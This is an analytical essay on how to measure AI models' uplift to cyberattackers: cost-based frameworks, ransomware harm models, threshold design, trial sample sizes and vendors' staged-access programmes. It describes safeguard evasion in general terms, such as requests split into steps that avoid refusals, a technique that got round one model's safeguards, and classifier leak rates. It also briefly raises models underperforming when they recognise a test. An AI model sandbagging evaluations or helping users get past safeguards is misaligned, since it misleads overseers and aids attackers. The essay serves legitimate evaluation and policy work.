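*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes measuring AI's effect on the cost of attacks. It argues that the main danger is a sharp drop in the cost of stages that used to take a lot of time, money or expertise. It distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Measuring cost can capture both, because AI can save a novice months of learning and an expert days of work.

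Their method has four steps:

1. Choose typical attack chains. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other incidents, and settled on seven, including phishing, malware and attacks on unknown software flaws.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest. For this they used timelines of past break-ins and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage.
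3. Test the model on those stages. The suggested measures include how long it takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the prompts require and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets.
4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model reduces the cost of attacks.

The researchers tried the approach on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI then mainly gave attackers more speed and scale. That conclusion is now out of date, but the results by skill still show what evaluators can miss if they test only exploitation, the usual focus. The model did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection. It succeeded on 40% of those tests, but on only about 6% of tests of exploiting vulnerabilities.

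Rodriguez and colleagues compare their score to an inflation index, which tracks the price of a typical basket of goods. Just as an index can hide differences in inflation between households that buy different things, a single score can hide differences between attackers who spend their time on different stages. Here is an invented example with two attackers who each need 100 hours.

| Stage | Skilled group | Hobbyist using known flaws |
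|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | 60 hours | 5 hours |
| Writing tools | 10 hours | 60 hours |
| Moving through the network | 30 hours | 35 hours |
| **Total if AI cuts tool-writing by 90%** | 91 hours | 46 hours |
| **Total if AI cuts finding a way in by 90%** | 46 hours | 95.5 hours |

Each AI cuts one stage by the same percentage, but the first mostly helps the hobbyist and the second mostly helps the skilled group. Averaging over the two attackers would make the AIs look almost equally dangerous. Developers using this method could publish a separate score for each kind of attacker.

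Cost is a poor measure when an attacker can't complete a stage at all. A 90% saving on the third stage is worthless to a novice who can never get past the second. A lower cost also doesn't show how many more attacks will follow, since a criminal might work fewer hours for the same income. An estimate of harm therefore has to include how many people attack and how often.

### A ransomware model, step by step

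In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the harm directly. They argue that capability thresholds don't measure risk, so a developer can't tell how much its safeguards reduce risk or whether those safeguards are sufficient. Their nine models cover attackers on a five-level scale, from amateur hackers to the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

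One model concerns organised criminals who attack companies with about 75 to 250 employees. They steal a company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. In the baseline, the attackers get no significant help from AI.

| Quantity | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of about ten people | 10 | Roughly 700 ransomware crews, narrowed to organised groups that choose targets of this size, use both forms of extortion and get in through software flaws |
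| Attempts per group per year | 200 | A compromise between 150 (from staff time), 350 (from past successes) and 400 (from the income a group needs) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | The chances of completing each necessary stage, multiplied together |
| Damage per success | About $0.8 million | $650,000 for recovery, plus an average ransom of $165,000, since about 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000 |

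The 2,000 attempts produce 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in damage a year. Most of the damage is money spent on recovery, which the criminals never receive. If AI raised each of the four quantities by a quarter, the annual damage would be about 2.4 times as high, or roughly $250 million.

The baseline is very uncertain. Varying only the number of groups across its plausible range, from 1 to 40, moves the estimated annual damage from $10 million to $410 million. The estimates also depend on one another. Two of the three estimates for attempts are based on a success rate of about 10%, but the rate in the model is 6.4%. At 6.4%, groups would need about 550 attempts to match past successes, or about 625 to earn the income they need.

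To account for AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Using benchmark tasks lets the researchers estimate the effect of models that don't exist yet, which no trial with human participants can do.

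For AI as capable as the best models of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, but AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. None of the four quantities was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios, so AI seemed to raise both the number and the quality of attacks.

This is weak evidence that skill makes no difference. The human experts estimated AI's effect only for the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. Where both humans and the model made estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

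The scenarios also don't compare attackers of different skill attempting the same attack. Amateurs send deceptive messages, criminals demand ransoms and states spy, so any difference between them could come from the type of attack rather than the attacker's skill. Expected harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The narrower ranges left out the highest values, which lowered the average even where AI might have had no effect. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

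Their method also has trouble with new attackers. If no beginners currently attack power plants, the baseline is zero, and no percentage increase can change that. Someone has to estimate directly how many beginners would start, which Murray and colleagues recognise as a different and harder problem.

### Adding the groups together

A simpler calculation shows why the group that gains most skill may not cause the most additional harm. For each group *i*, let *N* be the number of attempts, Δ*p* the increase in the success rate and *D* the damage per success. Then

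added harm = Σ *N*ᵢ × Δ*p*ᵢ × *D*ᵢ.

All the figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Attempts | Added success | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with a weak model | 10,000 | 2 points | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Experts with a weak model | 100 | 10 points | $5 million | $50 million |
| Novices with a strong model | 10,000 | 30 points | $200,000 | $600 million |

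With the weak model, AI adds 200 successful attacks by novices and only 10 by experts, but the experts' attacks cause five times as much harm in total. With the strong model, the added attacks by novices cause twelve times as much harm as the experts' did with the weak one. Even if the damage per attack stayed at $50,000, the larger number of added attacks would cause $150 million in harm, enough to put novices ahead. A company that decided to monitor only experts based on the weak model would need to revise that decision.

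The formula leaves out two effects that could make the novices' total larger. AI may increase the damage from attacks that would have succeeded anyway, and it may lead people to make more attempts. To include both, we can subtract the total harm without AI from the total harm with it:

added harm = *N*₁*p*₁*D*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀*D*₀.

Suppose the novices succeeded 5% of the time without AI and caused $25 million of damage. With the strong model they succeed 35% of the time and cause $700 million, so the added harm is $675 million, compared with $600 million under the simpler formula. If AI also doubles their attempts to 20,000, the added harm is almost $1.4 billion, so the number of people who take up the tool can matter as much as how much it helps each of them.

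Rare disasters could make the experts' added harm larger than the novices' again. If one in every thousand successful expert attacks cost $10 billion, the average damage would rise from $5 million to about $15 million, and the experts' added harm from $50 million to $150 million. But ten additional successes a year would produce such a disaster only about once a century, so records of past attacks would probably not include one. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because the experts who provide estimates find these losses hard to judge and may not include them properly in an average.

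### One threshold for all users

The case for a single threshold is that harm from different groups adds up. Suppose a developer allows up to $50 million of added harm from each of three groups, and a new model adds $40 million from each. The model stays within all three limits but adds $120 million in total, which would exceed a single limit of $100 million. With a single limit, the developer also wouldn't have to decide who counts as a novice.

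But nobody knows the inputs well enough. In the ransomware model, uncertainty about one input, the number of groups, changed the answer by a factor of 40. A developer that wanted to release an AI model could choose figures near the bottom of each range and honestly call them plausible.

Supporters can reply that every threshold relies on assumptions about harm, and that it's better to publish them. Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, and they hope regulators will eventually define acceptable risk in terms of expected harm. A regulator could also require developers to use the upper end of each range. This reply is a good argument for publishing the calculation, but it doesn't justify letting the calculation decide whether a model is safe, because almost any model could look unacceptable or safe depending on whether developers multiply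 four upper estimates or four lower ones.

### Separate thresholds for each kind of attacker

Setting a separate threshold for each type of attacker, instead of one for their combined gains, would show which safeguards a model needs. Refusals and account bans may stop a beginner who depends on one company's product. But a state agency might steal the model, so large gains for states are a reason to protect its parameters better. Separate thresholds would also make developers consider highly skilled, well-funded groups, which their frameworks mostly leave out.

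However, attackers don't fit neatly into categories. Ransomware can be rented, and some criminals only steal passwords and sell them. Someone with little skill can therefore carry out an attack that depends on several experts. AI agents blur the categories further, because a novice can hand them the work. Some categories also can't be tested directly, since no evaluator can recruit a state's best hackers for a realistic trial.

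Developers could partly solve this by defining categories by resources instead of personal skill. An evaluator could test which attacks an agent completes with a budget of $100 or $100,000, and with or without a skilled operator. The small budget without an operator would represent an opportunistic criminal, and the large budget with an operator a well-funded group. OpenAI's reference to "small organizations" partly does this, but it would need to specify the money, time and expertise such an organisation has. For a state, these tests would show only the minimum it could do, because they would leave out its own secret tools.

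### Thresholds on what the model does alone

RAND's retest showed that testing the model alone is much quicker and cheaper than running trials with people, so developers can do it before every release. The results apply to both novices and experts, because anyone who can start the agent can use what it does on its own. If the agent reliably completes an attack, there is little need to test whether a beginner could too.

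*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI could greatly help people before it can do the whole job. An agent that always completes nine stages of an attack but never the tenth would fail every test in which it works alone. But with its help, a criminal who can do the tenth stage half the time could complete half of all attacks, even if they could perhaps complete almost none before. The trial by Yu and colleagues gives evidence of a gap between what an agent can do alone and what people can do with it, since most of the experienced testers with an agent reached internal networks that the agent never reached alone.

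Developers can reply that they leave a safety margin. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, and it regards a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people might get the model to do. A developer could also set its threshold at partial completion, such as seven of the ten stages. According to the commentary on OpenAI's framework, small-scale misuse will probably appear before large-scale misuse, which gives a developer time to withdraw the model from its own service.

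Withdrawal doesn't help with open-weight models, and victims may take months to discover a break-in. The safety margin is the better reply, but a developer needs at least some trials with people to choose its size, because it depends on how much further people can get with the agent than the agent gets alone.

A threshold with two conditions would deal with most of this problem. A model would cross it either by completing an attack alone or by enabling a small, skilled team to complete attacks that the team couldn't complete without it. The second condition is needed mainly to cover skilled users, because they can do the stage that an agent can't. A novice who can't do that stage gains little on a long attack until the agent can do nearly everything, and by then the model is close to meeting the first condition.

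Simple attacks are the exception. Phishing with a deceptive message involves few stages, so even a chatbot can help a beginner with most of the work, and the largest increase in the models by Murray and colleagues was in phishing by amateurs. For these attacks, the threshold should depend on how many more people could succeed and how much damage their attacks would do in total, even if each one does little.

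## How should uplift be measured before a model is released?

AI developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a careful trial with people takes months. METR (2026) describes this mismatch in a post about a $1.9 million biology trial, during which developers launched four new frontier models. A developer that wants trial evidence before release therefore has to prepare the tasks, recruit the participants and set up the comparison group in advance, then add the new model at the end.

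### Who takes part

Real attackers won't volunteer for trials, so researchers have to recruit substitutes. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One said studies often confuse how well people use AI today with how well they would use the same model after a few years' practice. Another expected that people who had never used a chatbot would gain little at first but might succeed at the same task six months later. A model stays in use long after its release, so a trial should include security novices who already use AI every day. Recruiting only people who are new to both security and AI would probably understate the risk.

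Researchers should test participants on both kinds of skill before assigning them to groups. For trials with fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends sorting participants into blocks of similar skill and randomising within each block, so that chance doesn't put most of the skilled people in one group. A short hacking exercise without AI would probably sort them more accurately than a questionnaire.

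Evaluators also need to check their definition of a novice against the people who enroll. The laboratory trial that METR describes, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, admitted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Half of the participants still came from biological sciences.

### What the comparison group may use

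A pre-release trial ideally has three groups: one with search engines only, one with the best AI already available, and one with the new model. Suppose their success rates are 10%, 40% and 45%. The new model then adds 35 percentage points over search engines but only 5 over existing AI. If a developer reports only the smaller figure, it can release a series of models that each look harmless while the total uplift over search engines keeps rising. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

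People in the search-only group may also cheat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that they can use commercial AI after hours, and that bonuses for good results give them a reason to. In the laboratory trial, researchers blocked AI on the supplied laptops and the network. Only four of the 76 people in the search-only group admitted to using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. A cyber trial needs such controls more, because it has to offer bonuses to imitate a criminal's motivation.

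### What the AI group gets

RAND's cyber trial gave people chatbots, and within months an agent had solved the trial's challenges. A trial that can test only one kind of access should therefore use an agent, set up as an ordinary customer would have it.

Participants also need to learn to use the AI. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of AI training before being randomly assigned to a group, so training alone couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The training may not have been enough, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to help diagnose failed experiments. But more practice might not have changed the result. Growing cells was the only task with enough successes to check, and people who uploaded more images or used AI more were no more likely to succeed at it.

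Safeguards should be off for the main measurement, because that shows how much the model could help someone who bypasses them or steals the model. A smaller group with safeguards on would show how much the released product helps. Aguirre and colleagues report that 40% of the people who met refusals in RAND's trial needed three or more follow-ups, a delay that a determined attacker can tolerate.

Asking a model a few openly harmful questions is a poor way to measure uplift. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a study of eight hacking tasks that a novice might try, found that models rarely refused when users asked for help one step at a time, even when the same models identified the danger in a separate test.

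The model must also stay the same throughout the trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model chosen for a cyber study began refusing far more often after an unannounced update. The laboratory trial let participants switch to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so its result reflects a changing set of models. A developer running its own pre-release trial can freeze the version.

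### How hard, how long and what to count

Experts are bad at guessing how hard a task will be for novices. The laboratory trial's planners expected 18.8% of the search-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. At success rates that low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The planners had also expected growing cells to be difficult, but 55% of people managed it without AI.

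Developers should therefore try the tasks on real novices first. They could also have AI agents attempt the tasks, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested, to find broken tasks and unintended shortcuts cheaply.

Counting steps as well as completed attacks gets more information from each person. In the laboratory trial, 21 of the 22 recorded steps were reached by more people with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who get past an early step are also more likely to be counted at later ones. The trial's combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Reporting that estimate and range is more useful than reporting "no significant difference". *Script Kiddie Uplift* also counted steps. Over 101 attempts, its 38 novices got nearly one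 step further on average with code from AI. A cyber trial should report which step that was, since one more step at the start of an attack may not lead to more completed attacks.

Time limits can hide uplift too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) collected participants' best answers at regular intervals as they worked on computer-based biology tasks. People with AI kept improving on most of the tests, while those without it mostly did not, so the gap would have been smaller if the trial had stopped early. An AI agent can also work overnight, so a cyber trial should allow several days and record the hours of human attention separately.

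The main analysis should include everyone who was assigned to a group, even people who gave up. Among all participants in the laboratory trial, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). AI may have affected who kept attending, so the second comparison, though its result is clearer, has the same weakness as RAND's speeds for people who finished.

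### How many people the comparison needs

Finding out whether novices gain more than experts takes far more people than finding out whether AI helps. RAND's 157 participants, half of them with AI, can't settle it. Suppose a trial has four groups of 40 (novices and experts, each with and without AI), and that success rates are around 30%. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, for one skill level's uplift is

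√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

Comparing the two uplifts involves all four groups, each with its own chance error, so the standard error becomes

√(4 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.145, or 14.5 points.

RAND estimated that uplift on its easiest attack chain was 13 points larger for novices than for technical participants. If that were the true difference, a trial of this size would have only about a 15% chance of finding it statistically significant, and a nearly one in five chance of showing a larger gain for technical participants instead.

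Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which in this case requires

*n* = 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.13² ≈ 390 people in each group,

or about 1,560 in total. (The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.) The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

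A trial needs about 390 people in total to detect an average uplift of 13 points. This is the basis for the rule in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that comparing effects between groups takes about four times the sample. The rule assumes that the difference between the groups is as large as the average effect. If the difference is half as large, the trial needs 16 times as many people as it would to detect the average effect.

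Giving each person several tasks helps a great deal. The table assumes six tasks per person and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's results on different tasks.

| Design | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One task each | 390 | 1,560 |
| One task each, with the stricter 0.5% significance level that the guidelines recommend for new claims | 660 | 2,650 |
| Six tasks each, all with AI or all without | 163 | 650 |
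| Six tasks each, three with AI and three without | 91 | 180 (two groups) |

The last design needs so few people because it compares each person with themselves, which removes the effect of fixed differences in ability. The number actually needed would be higher, since people also differ in how much AI helps them. Novices may also learn from the AI on one task and apply the lesson when they do the next task without AI, which would make the uplift look smaller. Experts have less to learn in an afternoon, so this design suits them better, and it also suits a developer who can find only a few experts.

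METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because teams of experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define when the task is to produce something new. Success is easy to measure in cyber trials, though, since an attack on a test network either reaches its goal or doesn't.

A release decision usually depends on whether the model lets novices or experts do something dangerous that they couldn't do before, rather than on which group gains more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user and level of expertise. A developer can do this without proving that novices and experts gain different amounts.

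### Ruling out a large uplift

A developer can't show that its model is safe just by finding no significant effect. With 40 people in each group and success rates around 30%, an observed uplift of zero is compatible with a true uplift of up to 20 percentage points. To bring that limit down to 5 points, the developer would need about 650 people with AI and 650 without.

Measuring uplift costs much less with harder tasks. If almost nobody with AI succeeds, as with RAND's harder attack chains, a developer can rule out a large uplift without a comparison group. If 59 novices try an attack with AI and all of them fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar novices would succeed. Getting below 1% would take about 300 novices, all failing. This suggests including at least one attack that would do serious damage and that novices can almost never complete without AI. If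 some of them complete it with AI, the uplift will be clear without much statistical analysis.

These limits apply only to the attack tested. Another person Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that finding no uplift on one attack route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

### When the model's own score is a good guide

Developers will always test models alone more than they test people using them, because it is much cheaper. Whether model-only tests are good enough depends on how closely a model's score tracks what people achieve with it, and the two biology studies found very different results on this.

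Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On most of the tests, the models did better alone than the people did with AI help.

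| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (general laboratory research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% |

On the molecular biology test, people gained only about half as much from the models as they could have. Those who deferred more to the AI did better, so some seem to have lost marks by overruling its correct answers.

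Human judgment may have added less than the last row suggests. The models had to answer from a single prompt, while participants could search the web and use an AI research tool, and a few recognised questions whose answers were online. The fairest test of the model alone would give it the same tools and time as the participants.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts took. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that AI would close the gap if both groups had it.

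The models' test scores greatly overstated how much they would help novices in the laboratory. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts at answering troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and it was among the models that participants used. But AI didn't raise the share of people who completed the core tasks. Experts write the questions in such tests and use the right technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The novices also had to do the work by hand. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

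Most of these obstacles disappear when an agent carries out a cyberattack, because the novice doesn't have to ask good questions or act on the answers. The agent's solo score should then be close to what a novice can achieve with it, provided the novice doesn't interfere. For chatbots, the solo score will usually be higher than what a novice can achieve with them.

The estimate can be too low for skilled users, as it was for the experienced testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues. Models may also perform below their ability when they recognise a test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises this as a possible explanation for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's biology results. A trial with people may not avoid this problem, because the model may recognise that as a test too.

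Uplift depends on what people can already do without the model, so even an accurate score for an agent working alone doesn't measure it. An agent that completes 60% of attacks adds little except speed for people who already complete 58%.

### What developers have published

Amazon's safety framework defines an uplift study as a controlled trial with a comparison group. The company's published cyber evaluation of Nova Premier, its most capable model in 2025, did not meet that definition. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's internal security teams tried to get the model to write malicious software that avoids detection, and to find flaws in old versions of open-source programs. The paper describes no comparison group and gives neither the number of testers nor any scores.

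The teams concluded that the model met Amazon's safety requirements because it refused or its content filters intervened. That is evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show how much the model could help someone who got past them. The automated tests have the same problem. Nova Premier showed more security knowledge than its predecessor but solved no more capture-the-flag challenges, and Krishna and colleagues interpret this as a sign that its practical ability hadn't grown. Yet in one challenge they describe, the filters stopped the model before it could write the final attack. METR reviewed a different part of the evaluation, on automated AI research, and advised repeating some of those tests with the safeguards off.

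Expert testing like this can find dangerous abilities quickly, and it may be the only practical way to study rare skills. But it can't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same experts would have achieved in the same time without the model. Amazon could have had half of the experts work without it for little extra effort.

Meta's Llama 3 study had problems with practice effects, but it did compare people's results with and without the model. In biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that Anthropic is the only developer that runs uplift trials with experts, and that outsiders can't replicate those trials. Zhang and colleagues report that some earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

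Readers often can't tell how a developer tested a model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that the reports published with new models don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the test was a multiple-choice exam or a long planning exercise. A developer can keep the attack details secret and still publish the number of participants, how it tested their skill, what the comparison group could use, the time allowed, the safeguards and each group's success rate.

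### How quickly results expire

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a leading model could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. At that rate, it would have grown about fourfold between August 2025, when the newest models in RAND's trial were released, and May 2026, when the results were published. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded this trend.

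A test showing that novices can't complete an attack with this year's model goes out of date much faster than one showing that they can, because it is weak evidence about what they could do with the next model. If they can complete the attack now, they can probably do so with next year's model, at least until defences improve.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the automated tests that developers run at every release. If a trial shows that novices achieve half of what the agent does alone, the developer can apply that ratio to the next model's score, though the ratio will change as agents improve. METR also suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out. It sees the shortage of people who can run such trials as the main obstacle. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, but its $1.9 million cost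 was within the $0.4 million to $2.9 million range that METR gives for leading biology benchmarks.

### A sequence of tests

A developer can reserve expensive trials for the models that need them. Suppose it requires stronger safeguards if more than 10% of novices could complete a particular attack within a week.

Testing would start with the agent working alone, with its safeguards off, under several spending limits and with prompts like those a novice would write. If the agent usually completes the attack, the developer can treat the threshold as crossed and skip the human trial. Sperisen and colleagues' retest of RAND's challenges showed how cheap this step can be. If the agent fails, the developer should run it again with expert hints. If it still can't get past the early stages, it is unlikely to help a novice complete the rest.

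Anything in between calls for a small trial, with perhaps 30 novices and a few experts using the agent.

| Novices who complete the attack | Plausible success rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | Below 10% | Below the threshold for this model |
| 3 of 30 | 2% to 27% | Unclear: run a larger trial |
| 10 of 30 | 17% to 53% | Threshold crossed |

The small trial can't show whether novices gain more than experts, and it shouldn't be used to. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a significant average benefit when five participants used agents to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, but five were too few to examine who or what benefited most. A small trial is better for finding out how people succeed or get stuck, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends watching participants directly to learn this. If every novice stops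 at the same point and an expert gets past it with one sentence of advice, the developer has learned that a tutorial or a slightly better model could remove the barrier.

A larger trial narrows the plausible range for the true success rate. If 10% of 200 novices succeed, that range is about 6% to 15%, which still includes the threshold. When the true rate is that close to the threshold, no affordable trial will show whether the model has crossed it, so the developer should assume that it has.

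A large trial will rarely finish before the planned release date. METR accepts releasing some models before the results are in, provided misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards. It also wants developers to build and test those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because they can take months to develop. For an open-weight model, the large trial has to finish before release.

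## Who should get access to dangerous cyber capabilities, and in what order?

Anthropic and OpenAI both use staged access. The public gets models with safeguards against their use for hacking, and approved security workers get models that refuse less. Whether this gives defenders enough time depends on how good the vetting and safeguards are, and on how soon anyone can download a comparable open-weight model.

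### How the programmes work

In April 2026, Anthropic began by giving a preview of Claude Mythos, a model the public couldn't use, to organisations it had chosen for its Project Glasswing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* described the members in May as about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical software infrastructure. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) put the number with the preview at about 150 in June, so the programme may have grown, or the two outlets may have counted different things. Members had signed confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic said they had asked for. In May, after a member of Congress asked it to reconsider, Anthropic began letting them share information about threats with outsiders. A flaw in widely used software endangers everyone who runs it, so early access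 protects far fewer people if members must keep what they learn secret.

Anthropic has since opened its strongest model to applicants. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two models, released on 9 November, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, requests flagged by the cyber safeguards normally go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model, and Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Security workers can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers.

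OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced its two levels, Blue and Red, in August.

| Level | Who can apply | What the company checks or requires | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that vulnerabilities are real |
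| Anthropic, Red Team Access (up to 75 users) | Organisations | Also evidence of real testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access (up to 25 users) | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids | Also an in-depth review with the US government | High-risk testing of those systems |
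| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security, legal statements about use | General-purpose models without the filters that screen cyber requests |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations doing advanced authorised work | The same kinds of check | Models trained for security work |

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor approved users, though OpenAI gives less detail about how. Anthropic normally requires these users to let it retain their data, and people review the requests that automatic systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal work. Anthropic forbids some uses at every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks.

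OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* sets the terms for Daybreak. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell their access or pass it on to customers, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Applicants must be willing to answer further questions from OpenAI after they get access.

OpenAI released its latest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, in stages even within Daybreak Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small group of Red customers got it on 5 November, with the rest to follow over the following weeks. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* adds that organisations need separate approval for the model and must use single sign-on. Google's similar Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

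### What approval adds

Approval may affect which requests a model answers more than how capable the model is. OpenAI measured how often its models answered requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing logins or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0% under Daybreak Red. But the Cyber model wasn't consistently more capable. It did better on one test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. Sol did better on a harder exploit test at its standard length, and at finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

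Red customers will probably also get a more capable model with the next generation. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Shao reports that researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced less than a fifth as many exploits.

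Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model and differ only in their safeguards, so somebody who gets past all of Fable's cyber safeguards has the cyber abilities of Mythos without applying for access. Strong safeguards on Fable and careful vetting of Mythos users are therefore both necessary, because either is of little use if a criminal can easily get around the other.

### The US government's part

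In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a technique for getting round these safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew both models. MeriTalk reports that the department lifted the controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier, a program that screens requests, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

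A June executive order also called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, the result is a licensing system in practice. Developers have reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme when the same government has just forced a model off the market.

The US government also helps decide who gets Specialized Access, the most permissive tier, because Anthropic reviews every application with it. American officials would therefore help decide whether a foreign power company could use this tier to test its own grid. Few such companies should need Specialized Access, though, because Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure.

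### If novices gain most

If AI mainly turns novices into attackers, safeguards matter most on products anyone can buy. A novice is unlikely to pass a review for Red Team Access, and doesn't need to if the public model provides enough help.

The figure of over 99% covers one technique for getting round one set of safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how Fable would hold up against other techniques. The danger of a leak also depends on whether it is random or repeatable. Suppose a classifier lets through 1% of dangerous requests at random. Someone who needs a single answer and can ask 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it, but someone who needs ten particular answers, with one try at each, has practically no chance. An agent makes many requests during an attack, so random leaks wouldn't help it much. A technique that works nearly every time is far more dangerous, and a novice can copy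 it from whoever discovered it.

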